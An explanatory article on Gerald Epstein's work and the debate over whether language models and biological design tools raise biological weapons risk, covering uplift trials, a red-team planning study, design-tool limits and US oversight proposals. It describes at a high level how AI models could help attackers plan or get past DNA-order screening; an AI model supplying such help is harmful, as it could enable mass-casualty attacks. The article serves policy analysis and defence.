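# Gerald Epstein on how artificial intelligence may change biological weapons risk

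## Who is Gerald Epstein, and how does he judge whether a new technology is a threat?

Gerald L. Epstein is an American physicist and science-policy official who has worked since the early 1980s on weapons proliferation and, later, on biological research that people could misuse. Artificial intelligence is now part of that subject because it can explain laboratory work and help design biological molecules. Experts disagree about how much this helps people who previously could not make biological weapons to do so.

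Epstein came to biology from physics. His doctoral thesis at Berkeley measured the cosmic background radiation, the faint microwave glow left over from the early universe, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Gerald Epstein, PhD*. In 1983 he joined the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions until it closed in 1995. There he worked on missile defence, arms control in space and fusion energy, and directed a 1993 study of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, according to his National Defense University biography. He spent 1989 to 1991 away from the agency, running a Harvard project on the relationship between military and civil technologies, and co-wrote a book on it, *Beyond Spinoff*.

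After that he moved between government and research institutes. He worked on national security science at the White House from 1996 to 2001. In 2012 he returned to government as a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, which lent him back to the White House science office as assistant director for biosecurity and emerging technologies. From July 2018 until he retired in April 2023, he was a research fellow at the US military's National Defense University. By April 2025 he was an adjunct senior scientist at RAND, a nonprofit policy research institute.

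Most of this experience is in advising people who must make decisions about a technology before anyone knows how it will turn out, and little of it is training in how to grow microbes. The Harvard project dealt with technologies that have both military and commercial uses. This background may be why he pays so much attention to the people and markets around a technology.

### Weapons, tools and know-how

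A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin, together with a means of spreading it, intended to harm people, animals or plants. A dangerous microbe in a hospital freezer becomes part of a weapon only when someone has a way to spread it and wants to. Nicole Wheeler's 2025 review article, *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, cites two cases from the United States: the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, and a religious commune's contamination of salad bars in an Oregon town in 1984, which made 751 people ill.

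Dual-use research is research done for good ends whose results someone could also use to cause harm. At Brookings' *Building Resilience* (2025), a public event in Washington, Epstein gave the example of a knife, which you can use to cut your dinner or stab someone. He added that almost everything is dual use at some level, so the label alone doesn't distinguish risky research from the rest. US policy uses a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", for research whose possible harm is large enough that a laboratory should stop and think before going ahead.

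A large language model is a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, that answers questions and carries out tasks in text. A biological design tool is a more specialised AI model, trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity consultant and former UN weapons inspector, told the Brookings audience that a scientist with a hundred candidate designs for a protein once had to build them all. He said a prediction tool can now pick out the five or so that are likely to fold properly.

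How much either kind of system matters for security depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources already available. Suppose one group of students gets a search engine, another gets the same search engine plus a chatbot, and both attempt the same task. The uplift is the difference between their results. If a good textbook was already available, the difference may be small, even if the chatbot's answers look impressive.

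Uplift is hard to judge from written answers alone because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to convey in writing. A baker, for example, can tell by touch when dough is ready, which is hard to learn from a recipe. Several countries invested heavily in biological weapons during the Second World War, but as Wheeler notes, technical and logistical hurdles often kept them from using these weapons successfully. This suggests that a well-funded programme could know a good deal on paper and still not have a working weapon.

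### The 2023 workshop

National Defense University published *How Emerging Technologies Become Emerging Threats* on 30 April 2023, the month Epstein retired. The university lists the report under his name, but it summarises the discussions and conclusions of a workshop group, so the conclusions are not necessarily all his own. The purpose was to understand how technologies become threats, so that society can better reduce the risk and perhaps govern the technologies better.

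The report's summary refers to technologies that "contribute to, or constitute" threats, which is a useful distinction. Some technologies may be dangerous more or less in themselves. Others add to a danger that exists for different reasons, as a better printing press adds to the danger of forgery. The participants found that social, cultural, political, economic and other factors help determine whether a technology becomes a threat. The same technology can therefore be a serious threat in one country or decade and a minor one in another, and nobody could tell which from its technical specification.

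DNA made to order is a useful example because both vaccine researchers and would-be attackers could use it. At the Brookings event, Epstein described a general change in biotechnology that he called "commodification", in which researchers now buy from specialised vendors what they once spent considerable time and effort making themselves. Customers don't need the tacit knowledge that went into making the product, so this economic change can let more people do more even without any new technical capability.

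This is a reason to worry, but Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and sat on the panel Epstein was moderating, pointed out that fewer laboratories now make their own DNA, precisely because buying it is so cheap and easy. The work has moved to companies, which can check their orders. If every laboratory had bought a cheap machine instead, the chemistry might have been identical and the problem much harder to manage. Casagrande added that many of these service firms grew out of parts of biotechnology that have nothing to do with pathogens, and that they often do not know the safety principles, or even the export laws, that apply to them. Two firms with the same equipment can therefore present quite different risks.

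Epstein had already reasoned about AI in much this way. In December 2022 he and Amy Nelson, a foreign-policy researcher, published an article with Brookings, *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation*, on a branch of the Chinese military responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare. They first looked at the technology and found that at least five of the twelve major military uses of AI that China was developing were integral to the branch's mission. They then considered what else would help or hinder the branch. It had a mandate to innovate, support from the leadership and growing links with commercial technology firms. But it had difficulty attracting and keeping skilled staff, China could not make the most advanced chips, Western research partners were growing wary, and the military lacked combat experience, which left it short of real data on which to build decision aids.

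They concluded that earlier estimates of China's AI capabilities were "likely overblown", but they still saw danger. They wrote that AI systems adopted under these conditions might be fragile or unreliable, and that a military relying on opaque systems with uncertain ways of failing could do a lot of damage. An obstacle can make a technology both less effective and more hazardous, so rating the technology only from weak to strong misses the added hazard.

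Epstein showed the same habit when the chair at Brookings asked him how to build a better system for tracking bird flu. He replied that he had been thinking about why it was difficult. A false alarm about infected livestock can put billions of dollars at risk, and farm workers without immigration papers have reason to stay away from hospitals. Even if the tests work well, the people who would have to use them may prefer not to know the results.

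### What the approach catches, and what it leaves out

A list of advanced capabilities would have missed the Oregon case, because the commune needed no new technology, only a motive and access to restaurants. The same list would have overrated the wartime programmes. Recent work on governments also supports looking beyond capabilities. According to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in October 2025 that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national weapons programmes, because a government has to want one.

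Epstein also uses motive to distinguish deliberate attack from natural disease. Pathogens mutate and defeat antibiotics, he said at Brookings, but "They don't read the paper." Human adversaries can read about defences and adjust to them. A technology that helps find weak points in a defence is therefore a greater concern when an enemy could use it.

The workshop's finding identifies relevant factors but not their weights, so analysts have to judge how much a renewed rivalry, for example, should count against a shortage of skilled staff. In 2021 Epstein published an article on biodefence and great-power competition. The university describes it as exploring the increased likelihood that Russia and China would develop and perhaps use biological weapons. Cross and Carus also look beyond the technology, but they set out to counter alarm about state programmes. The two positions do not flatly contradict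 each other, but one suggests more concern about such programmes and the other less, and the workshop's finding cannot settle which is nearer the truth.

It also gives no dates. By April 2025 Nevo was naming R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among systems that did far better than experts on a test of practical virology questions. Nelson and Epstein had made a narrower claim, about one branch of the Chinese military, and had noted that much of China's investment in AI was commercial, so this does not refute them. But anyone who had expected the chip shortage to keep holding back Chinese AI in general would have been proved wrong in a little over two years.

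Nevo raised a harder problem on Epstein's own panel, citing the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Kahn imagined a doomsday machine that anyone could build from about ten dollars' worth of materials. The world's destruction would then be almost inevitable, and only the timing would be uncertain. If the machine cost millions, few organisations could build one, and governments could regulate them much more easily. This argument bears on the workshop's finding. Social and political factors matter a great deal when only a few people can do harm with a technology, because most of them will not want to. As the number grows, so does the chance that one of them will want to, and politics and culture matter less. However well assessors understand motives, they therefore also need some measure of how many people a technology enables, which studies of uplift try to supply.

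Biological weapons are nowhere near Kahn's ten-dollar example. Nevo himself thinks one reason there has been no successful large-scale biological attack is that capable people are rare and terrorist groups struggle to recruit them. That obstacle is social, but a technical change could remove it if AI could do the work of the people these groups fail to recruit. Social and technical factors are therefore less separate than the workshop's finding might suggest.

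Regulators need criteria they can apply. As Epstein explained at Brookings, US policy on dual-use research of concern lists certain organisms and certain types of experiment, and a project that involves both a listed organism and a listed type of experiment has to be reviewed. This list of technical features has all the faults of such lists, but a laboratory manager can check a proposal against it in an afternoon, which nobody can do with "cultural factors". The broader approach seems better suited to deciding what belongs on the list, and when to revise it, than to replacing it.

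### Where Epstein deals with AI

His public record on AI is small for someone so closely involved with the subject, and it includes no known book or long article on AI and biological weapons. His 2022 article with Nelson is about military AI and doesn't discuss biology. In December 2020, he and several co-authors published a paper in *Nature Communications* on attribution, which means finding out who made or released a biological agent. It accompanied a technical paper that used machine learning to recognise the source of engineered DNA, so AI appears there as a tool for investigators.

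Epstein took up AI and biology together in public as moderator of the Brookings event of 30 April 2025. He remarked that it was amazing to have gone an hour and a half in a Washington meeting without hearing about AI. Then he asked the panel what risks it brings to laboratories, how people might misuse it outside them, and whether it could also improve safety. Nevo, Casagrande and Hayley Severance of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, gave the answers, which reflect their views, not necessarily his. When Epstein later asked about regulation, Nevo said he was always interested in Epstein's own thoughts on such questions, but Epstein let the panel continue.

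His other recent work bears on AI only indirectly. The April 2023 workshop report concerns emerging technologies in general. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, a January 2025 white paper with Ben Snyder and three others, and his own 2025 article, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, are about the oversight of laboratory research. That oversight would matter to anyone who tried to turn an AI system's design into a living organism. Epstein was also one of two peer reviewers of Wheeler's February 2025 article, which discusses AI and biological weapons at length, but the conclusions are Wheeler's and Epstein does not necessarily share them.

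## Do language models and biological design tools make biological weapons easier to build, or worse?

Epstein's fullest known statement on this question is a single paragraph written with four co-authors. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* that AI systems "could enable users to circumvent current biosecurity safeguards and facilitate misuse". They thought language models might give step-by-step instructions to people who lack the specialist training such work now requires. They also thought design tools might let someone produce a working equivalent of a regulated toxin that synthesis screening, the checks DNA suppliers make on orders, would fail to recognise. They added that a combination of AI systems may one day help a malicious user develop more dangerous agents.

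They placed AI within a longer trend in biotechnology, where major new techniques since 2000 have taken about five years on average to go from discovery to wide commercial sale. Contract firms run experiments for clients, and "cloud laboratories", automated facilities that customers operate over the web, have no consistent security standards. An AI system might explain what to buy and how to get past the seller's checks. On this view, much of the danger comes from gaps that existed before AI, and AI makes closing them more urgent. They also wrote that very little amateur biology, if any, poses a significant risk.

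The paragraph shows how AI could help an attacker but doesn't estimate how much. It is based on other people's articles and reports from 2023 and 2024, not on original tests. Epstein has made no known public statement, alone or with others, that estimates how much AI would help or responds to the experiments published since.

Caution may be part of the reason. At Brookings in April 2025 he talked about "information hazards", meaning true information that people may need to reduce a risk but others could exploit to do harm. He had considered a question for the panel about which approach to causing harm was the most concerning, but said he was not sure he wanted to answer it, "because people might be interested". Someone who takes that view will leave some of his reasoning unpublished, so we can infer little from his silence about how worried he is.

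### Two different dangers

The white paper's paragraph draws partly on *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which separates the risks of language models from those of design tools. Jonas Sandbrink, then at Oxford, argued that language models mainly lower barriers, because they can supply dual-use information and so remove some of the difficulties that held back earlier weapons programmes. He thought design tools mainly extend what skilled people can do, and might eventually make possible biological agents worse than any found in nature.

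This distinction matters because the two dangers involve different people. An experienced virologist gains little from a chatbot that explains laboratory basics, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory can do little with a tool that predicts how a protein will behave. Nevo worried most that more people could gain abilities experts already have, which could happen even if no AI system designed anything new.

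Epstein has also worried about worse agents in work unrelated to AI. In his 2025 article on pathogen research, he criticised the 2024 US policy for leaving out a principle that earlier policies had contained. The principle was meant to stop researchers from building a pandemic pathogen that would probably never cause a pandemic without their work. The same objection would apply to a pathogen designed by an AI system, but he has not publicly made that connection.

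### Why the number of barriers matters

As an invented example, suppose an attack requires five steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. All five have to work, so the overall chance of success is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

| What changes | Calculation | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5⁵ | about 3% |
| One step rises to 90% | 0.9 × 0.5⁴ | about 6% |
| Four steps rise to 90% | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 | about 33% |
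| All five steps rise to 90% | 0.9⁵ | about 59% |

An AI system that is excellent at one step therefore nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success, but failure remains very likely. Help with every step multiplies the chance by about nineteen. A single very hard step can cancel most of that benefit. If the chance of success rises to 90% at four steps but is only 1% at the fifth, the overall chance stays below 1%.

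In real attempts, the steps are not independent, since a person who is good at one kind of laboratory work is likely to be good at another. People can also try again. If our attacker gets two attempts at every step, the chance of completing each step rises from 50% to 75% and the overall chance rises to about 24%, even without AI. So an assistant that helps a beginner work out what went wrong could matter more than one that recites the right procedure, because it improves the next attempt. A test that asks a model for facts doesn't measure this kind of help.

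### What the tests of language models found

The best-known early experiment tested planning through a red-team study, in which people play the part of an adversary. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and RAND outlined the set-up in its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Teams of experts posed as malicious non-state groups, received realistic scenarios and had to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges then scored how workable the plans were.

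Scores did not differ measurably between the two sets of teams. The models produced troubling material, but much of it mirrored what was already online.

The study is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested the models of 2023. RAND said that these models did not measurably change the risk of an attack, which is slightly more than the design can support. The study assessed only written plans, which are one part of an attack, and with so few teams it could easily have missed a modest effect.

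By April 2025 the written evidence looked quite different. The virology test that Nevo cited at Brookings came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and professors had built it from practical questions their students often ask. The models beat the experts even when each expert answered only questions from their own subfield. The test comes closer to measuring tacit knowledge than a textbook exam does, because it covers what people usually learn from a supervisor. But models still can't do the physical lab work, and Nevo himself warned that a benchmark is not reality and that many barriers might remain outside it.

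Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments that rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011. They also considered past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses step by step. If people can write a skill down in enough detail, it is no longer wholly tacit, and a language model can pass it on.

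The Norwegian case is good evidence that a person can do difficult laboratory work alone from written sources, but weaker evidence about how often such people succeed. We know about this man because his bomb worked, and there is no comparable record of everyone who gave up. A bomb is also easier to make than a biological weapon in some respects, because its chemicals do not have to be kept alive and it does not need to spread from person to person.

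Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, has long argued the opposite. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said that policymakers still underestimate how hard the steps are. They require skill, but people also have to keep working together and sharing what they learn in secret, which both states and terrorist groups have struggled to do. Brent and McKelvey's case doesn't address that part of her argument, because a man working alone has no one to coordinate with. But if AI lets one person do work that used to require a team, some of the organisational problem disappears too. We can't tell from her historical cases whether that will happen, because nobody in them had AI to help.

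### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

The dispute is partly about how beginners perform in the laboratory, which a randomised trial has now tested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who worked between June and August 2025 on tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus. The trial randomly assigned them to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone.

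About 5.2% of the people with language models (four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without (five people). The trial therefore gives no evidence that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists, and the work remained very hard for nearly everyone. But so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit in the main measure.

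The results on the individual tasks are weak evidence of such a benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

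A gain of that size would matter if it were real and applied to every step. In the invented example, multiplying each 50% chance by 1.4 gives 70%, which raises the overall chance from about 3% to about 17%. The trial can't confirm such a gain, and its result for the whole workflow doesn't support one, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a real difference.

The trial did not require participants to obtain restricted materials, hide what they were doing or spread anything. They were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about a graduate student with two years of practice, who might get more from the same models because she knows which questions to ask. They also had only weeks, while a determined group might take years, and models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. RAND tested only planning and this trial tested only laboratory work, so neither covers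 an attempt from beginning to end, which no experiment could do ethically.

Measurement of uplift is therefore likely to stay behind the technology. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on a June 2025 expert meeting, noted that testing lags behind what the models can do and that tacit knowledge makes uplift harder to measure. A trial with people takes months to run and publish, and by then the chatbot they used is out of date. Question-and-answer tests are quick, but they measure the part of the problem that models have largely mastered.

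### What design tools can make

There is less evidence on biological design tools than on language models. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the design tools' security risks, because most earlier assessments had examined general chatbots.

The committee's main finding was that design tools could already help to design or alter relatively simple things, such as single proteins, including toxins, but could not design a new virus capable of replicating and spreading. One obstacle, according to a figure in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, was the models' limited ability to "accurately model and predict pathogenesis", the process by which an organism causes disease. While a toxin mostly has to do one thing, a virus has to enter a cell, copy itself, escape the immune system and reach another person, and a change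 that improves one of these abilities may ruin another. The committee also stressed that a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, which still takes skill, equipment and materials.

This broadly matches the white paper from two months earlier, in which Epstein and his co-authors treated altered toxins as a present possibility and more dangerous agents as a future one. It also suggests that design tools could enable only a limited kind of harm at the time, because a toxin can kill the people exposed to it but does not multiply and cannot start an epidemic.

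Researchers have since used an AI model to design something that replicates, not just individual molecules. The model wrote complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked when built in the laboratory. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist, told 80,000 Hours that they functioned better than the best natural ones found before, and called the result "huge".

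Moulange also described this as a "very narrow subdomain of biology". Bacteriophages do not infect people. Their genomes are small, and researchers can make many candidates, test them on a dish of bacteria and throw away the failures, so a model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Nobody can cheaply and safely test whether a new virus spreads between humans. The model's developers had also chosen to leave viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, so the result does not show what a model trained on them could do. Another developer could include them.

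Experts in a well-equipped laboratory built these viruses. For now, the result supports Sandbrink's view that design tools increase what already skilled people can do, and it provides almost no evidence about beginners. Language models and design tools may not stay separate, though. Nevo pointed out that language models can already operate design tools for a user. If this becomes reliable, a beginner may no longer need to understand the design tool, but would still have to make what it designed.

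### Who would want such a weapon?

The points above concern the ability to build biological weapons. Cross and Carus stressed that a government must first want them, and held that states have mostly avoided them because they are of little military use. An army usually wants a weapon that works at once, hits the intended target, and can be stopped. Disease acts slowly, depends on the weather and the victims' health, and may spread back to the country that released it. If this is why governments have avoided biological weapons, making them easier to build changes little, since many governments could have built them decades ago.

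This argument is persuasive for most states, but the Soviet Union is a large exception. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran an enormous secret programme to develop them. Its leaders evidently saw some use in the weapons, or feared that their rivals did. A state's decision to pursue biological weapons depends partly on how useful its government believes they are, even if that belief is wrong.

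The argument doesn't apply well to terrorists. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible has no front line to protect and may not care that an epidemic is slow or uncontrollable. A few such groups could even be attracted by that. Most terrorists have more ordinary aims that guns and bombs serve well enough, which is a reason to expect few attempts. But this is not the reason Cross and Carus gave, and it is less reassuring if a handful of people can do great harm. AI could also affect whether a group chooses biological weapons at all. Hayley Severance suggested at Brookings that analysts should look at the stages before production, when a group is still forming the idea and deciding why it wants this weapon.

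Better-designed agents would also test the argument as it applies to states. Sandbrink warned that design tools might one day make biological weapons more predictable and better targeted, which would remove the faults that Cross and Carus rely on. The bacteriophage work is far from achieving this, and the National Academies' findings suggest that the necessary understanding of disease did not exist in 2025. If that understanding develops, governments will probably benefit first, because they already employ the scientists who could use it. Governments also have the least need of a chatbot's help with laboratory basics, so a trial with beginners would not detect the change.

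## What should governments, laboratories and AI companies do?

Epstein's proposals are mostly about laws and institutions. He wants rules on the riskiest pathogen research to cover everyone in the United States, and one agency to run them. These rules would also apply to people who had help from an AI system.

### A law that covers private laboratories

The US policy on experiments that might make a pathogen able to cause a pandemic applies only to federally funded work. At Brookings, Epstein said he wanted privately funded researchers to go through the same review and wanted it to be a crime if they didn't, partly because the FBI can't investigate something that isn't a crime. If you reported a neighbour for working on a pandemic pathogen in his garage, the police might have no grounds to visit him. In a 2024 Undark interview, *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*, Epstein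 contrasted this with anthrax, which nobody may keep in a basement without the government's permission.

Epstein called legislation "a pretty blunt instrument". Congress has little technical expertise, and if it gets a law wrong, only another law can fix it. But he saw no other way to govern research that receives no federal money. He also thought liability insurers might demand more care from laboratories, because a laboratory that started an outbreak could owe compensation to the people it harmed.

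Nobody knows how much research such a law would affect. Epstein, who helped write the White House guidance behind the federal review, told Undark he was surprised that only four projects had gone through the review between 2017 and 2024. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 53 of 368 at federally funded institutions (14%) said their workplace did research of this kind. Epstein didn't know whether many of them had misunderstood the definition or a lot of research was escaping review.

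Snyder and colleagues, who include Epstein, thought the 14% was probably too high but still suggested that there was more such research than four projects. They calculated that 50 new projects a year would make up less than 0.1% of the roughly 58,000 awards the National Institutes of Health makes annually. At that number, the strictest reviews would affect very few biologists. But the 50 is an assumption, and they could only guess at the number for private laboratories.

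### A single agency

Several federal bodies now share oversight of biological research. At Brookings, Epstein compared them to agencies that each hold one tool, with nobody responsible for deciding which tool a new problem needs. When the chair asked which policy would most improve safety over the next three years, Epstein chose creating a new body to make those decisions.

Snyder and colleagues wanted this body to be independent of every department that funds or conducts biological research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, for example, enforce rules on dangerous pathogens that their own laboratories must also follow. In 2025 a national commission on biotechnology proposed a similar office, Biostar, inside the Commerce Department. Epstein preferred an independent body but said he would support one in Commerce if that was what Congress would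 accept.

Other specialists have reached much the same conclusion. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for a single agency, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) asked Congress to create one.

Jason Bannan, a former FBI scientist on Epstein's panel, was more sceptical. He said that governments like to respond to a crisis by creating a new body, and that the agencies that fund research could start enforcing their existing guidelines at once. That would be quicker, but a funding agency can't enforce its guidelines on a laboratory that doesn't want its money, so Bannan's approach leaves open the gap that worries Epstein most.

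Many scientists object to the burden of oversight. In Think Global Health's *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function Research Oversight*, Ben Snyder noted that federally funded scientists report spending more than 40% of their time on meeting requirements. The figure doesn't show how much of that time goes on biosafety, but it explains why they don't welcome another regulator. Snyder and colleagues found little evidence on whether many current safety requirements work. Casagrande told the Brookings audience that the United States had spent much less than a million dollars in twenty years on experiments to find out how to make laboratory work safer.

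Snyder and colleagues replied that one agency could merge duplicate rules and drop those that achieve little. It would treat most breaches as mistakes to learn from, keep penalties for recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing, and give legal protection to laboratories that followed its advice. They noted that Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more unified systems and productive biologists. This is good evidence that strict oversight and good science can coexist, but it doesn't show what the change would cost the United States.

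Epstein also thinks regulators need researchers' cooperation. He said at Brookings that the government can force people to comply, but that rules work badly unless the people who must follow them understand the reasons for them and can suggest better ways to reach the same goal.

### Checks on DNA orders

Epstein's most specific proposal related to AI is about synthesis screening. Snyder and colleagues would require it of every company that sells DNA or RNA to US customers, and of the makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own. The supplier would compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms, confirm who the customer is, and ask for a legitimate reason if anything looked worrying. If the answers didn't resolve the concern, the company would refuse the order and tell law enforcement. The new agency might also look for suspicious patterns across suppliers.

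Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, but their procedures differ. Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks while careless competitors can sell more cheaply and quickly. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage within the United States, but it doesn't apply to foreign suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough as designing new organisms becomes easier. Nevo suggested at Brookings that suppliers use AI design tools to predict what an ordered sequence would do. Snyder and colleagues wanted regulation generally to rely less on lists and more on risk, but didn't explain how a supplier would measure that risk for an unfamiliar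 sequence.

### US rules in late 2026

The United States still has no known law that requires all DNA suppliers to screen orders.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations, on about 60 dangerous agents | Anyone who holds a listed agent | In force |
| 2024 policy on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens | Institutions that receive federal research money | President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025; none known to be in force |
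| 2024 framework for synthesis screening | Buyers who use federal money | President Trump ordered an update in May 2025; none known to be in force |

Think Global Health reported that the May 2025 order allowed 90 days for the new screening rules and 120 days for the new research policy, so both were due by early September 2025. Until the new research policy appears, the order pauses federally funded work in the United States that makes pathogens more dangerous. The order also called for a proposal to extend oversight to private research, which Epstein had been advocating. The 2024 screening framework was due to cover benchtop machines from October 2026, but it is unclear whether that date still applies after the order.

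Congress is considering the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026. According to FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity*, the bill would require the White House to identify gaps in oversight and plan how to consolidate it, possibly in a new agency. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

New rules also have to suit very different laboratories, because a university with a large safety office can follow a complicated rule much more easily than a small company can. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, a 2025 paper on putting the order into practice, argues for flexible oversight and for federal money to train the staff who apply it.

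### Finding out who made it

Attribution comes after an attack or accident, but the prospect of it may prevent some attacks. Epstein co-wrote a *Nature Communications* paper on this subject, *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020). It starts from the fact that there are usually many ways to make the same genetic change. Engineers choose which genetic parts to use, where to get them and how to insert them, and these choices reflect their training, habits and supplies. Together, the choices form a "methodological signature".

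A machine-learning model can learn to recognise these signatures from engineered DNA whose makers are known. It finds combinations of features that are common in one laboratory's work and rare elsewhere, then ranks the likely makers of a new sequence. The first such model, in 2018, identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. By 2020 a newer model was right 70% of the time when choosing among more than 1,000 laboratories, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess. The newer model could also estimate its own uncertainty and suggest which country a sequence came from.

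An error rate of three in ten is still far too high for accusing a government of a biological attack. Lewis and colleagues therefore wanted investigators to combine the tool's result with intelligence reports and the circumstances of the outbreak. The tool can also identify only laboratories in its training data, which came from scientists who had openly deposited their work in a public collection. A secret weapons programme is especially likely to be missing. If half of real culprits had never deposited anything, and the tool were still right about 70% of the others, it would be right only about 35% of the time overall.

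The authors expected better attribution to deter people who count on staying anonymous, make careless laboratories more careful, and reduce the risk of blaming the wrong country. They thought attribution research was less likely than other biodefence work to alarm rival states, because it has little use in making weapons.

Attribution does little to deter a group that wants to claim responsibility, or a government that expects to lie its way out of the consequences. The method doesn't work on organisms that nobody has engineered, and the person who designed an organism may not be the one who released it. A skilled attacker may also try to mislead investigators, although the authors pointed out that this takes extra effort and may leave its own traces.

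They also expected attribution to improve as biotechnology grew, because engineers would publish more data and use more varied methods. But if many laboratories come to rely on the same few AI design tools, their work may look more alike. Even so, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes better attribution among its priority safeguards.

### RAND's nine measures

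In August 2026 RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Defence in depth means layering several safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* names Steph Guerra as the lead author. Epstein has advised RAND but has no known part in the report, so its conclusions should not be taken as his.

The strategy covers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Nevo put COVID-19 deaths at about 20 million, so the threshold is around 200 million if we measure scale by deaths. Attacks like the anthrax letters fall far below it. A government that adopted only this strategy would still need a plan for smaller attacks, which are probably much more likely.

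The nine measures fall into four classes:

- limiting access to dangerous information, including some biological data and AI tools
- restricting the materials needed to make a weapon
- detecting signs of misuse early
- deterring people from trying

The third class includes pooling warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since a pattern may be visible only when someone combines them. RAND also counts preparation for outbreaks as deterrence. An attacker who expects vaccines and protective equipment to limit the damage has less reason to attack.

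RAND's analysts sorted attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology capabilities nearly match America's. Lone attackers are easier to block because they depend on other people for almost everything, including instructions, materials and perhaps a hired service, and any of these suppliers might refuse. A state has its own scientists, laboratories and factories, so a refusal from an American company may hardly slow it down. But others can threaten a state's leaders, territory and economy, and they have no such leverage over a lone attacker who expects to die.

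In a hypothetical example, if nine measures each independently stopped 30% of attempts, about 4% of attempts would get through (0.7⁹). If only three of those measures affected a particular attacker, about 34% of that attacker's attempts would get through (0.7³). The number of safeguards is therefore a poor guide to safety without knowing which attackers each one affects. The most worrying attacker may be a rich, ideologically driven group, which could be hard to block and deter.

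ScholarPeer reported that several of the measures weaken if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest take more than four years to build. Synthesis screening and limits on AI models seem especially likely to weaken, because DNA suppliers operate in many countries and people can download models from anywhere. Attribution depends less on foreign companies' cooperation, although foreign data would improve it. Any measure that takes more than four years must also last through at least one presidential election, which can be hard. The 2024 screening framework, for example, grew out of an order by President Biden that his successor revoked.

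### Rules for AI models and biological data

Epstein is not known to have proposed licensing AI models, testing them before release or restricting their training data. Snyder and colleagues wanted the new agency to monitor how people might misuse AI to make biological weapons, and to study whether the definition of dual-use research should include some uses of AI in biology. This work would give the government better information, but would not by itself stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

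In August 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere, including Doni Bloomfield and Jaspreet Pannu, went further. In the journal *Science*, they proposed compulsory rules for advanced biological models trained with very large amounts of computing power or on especially sensitive data. Developers would have to test these models for dangerous abilities, but most biological models would not be regulated. Epstein, who has been a contributing scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was not an author.

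The United States is not known to have adopted the proposal. Biden's order had required developers to report on biological models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but that requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

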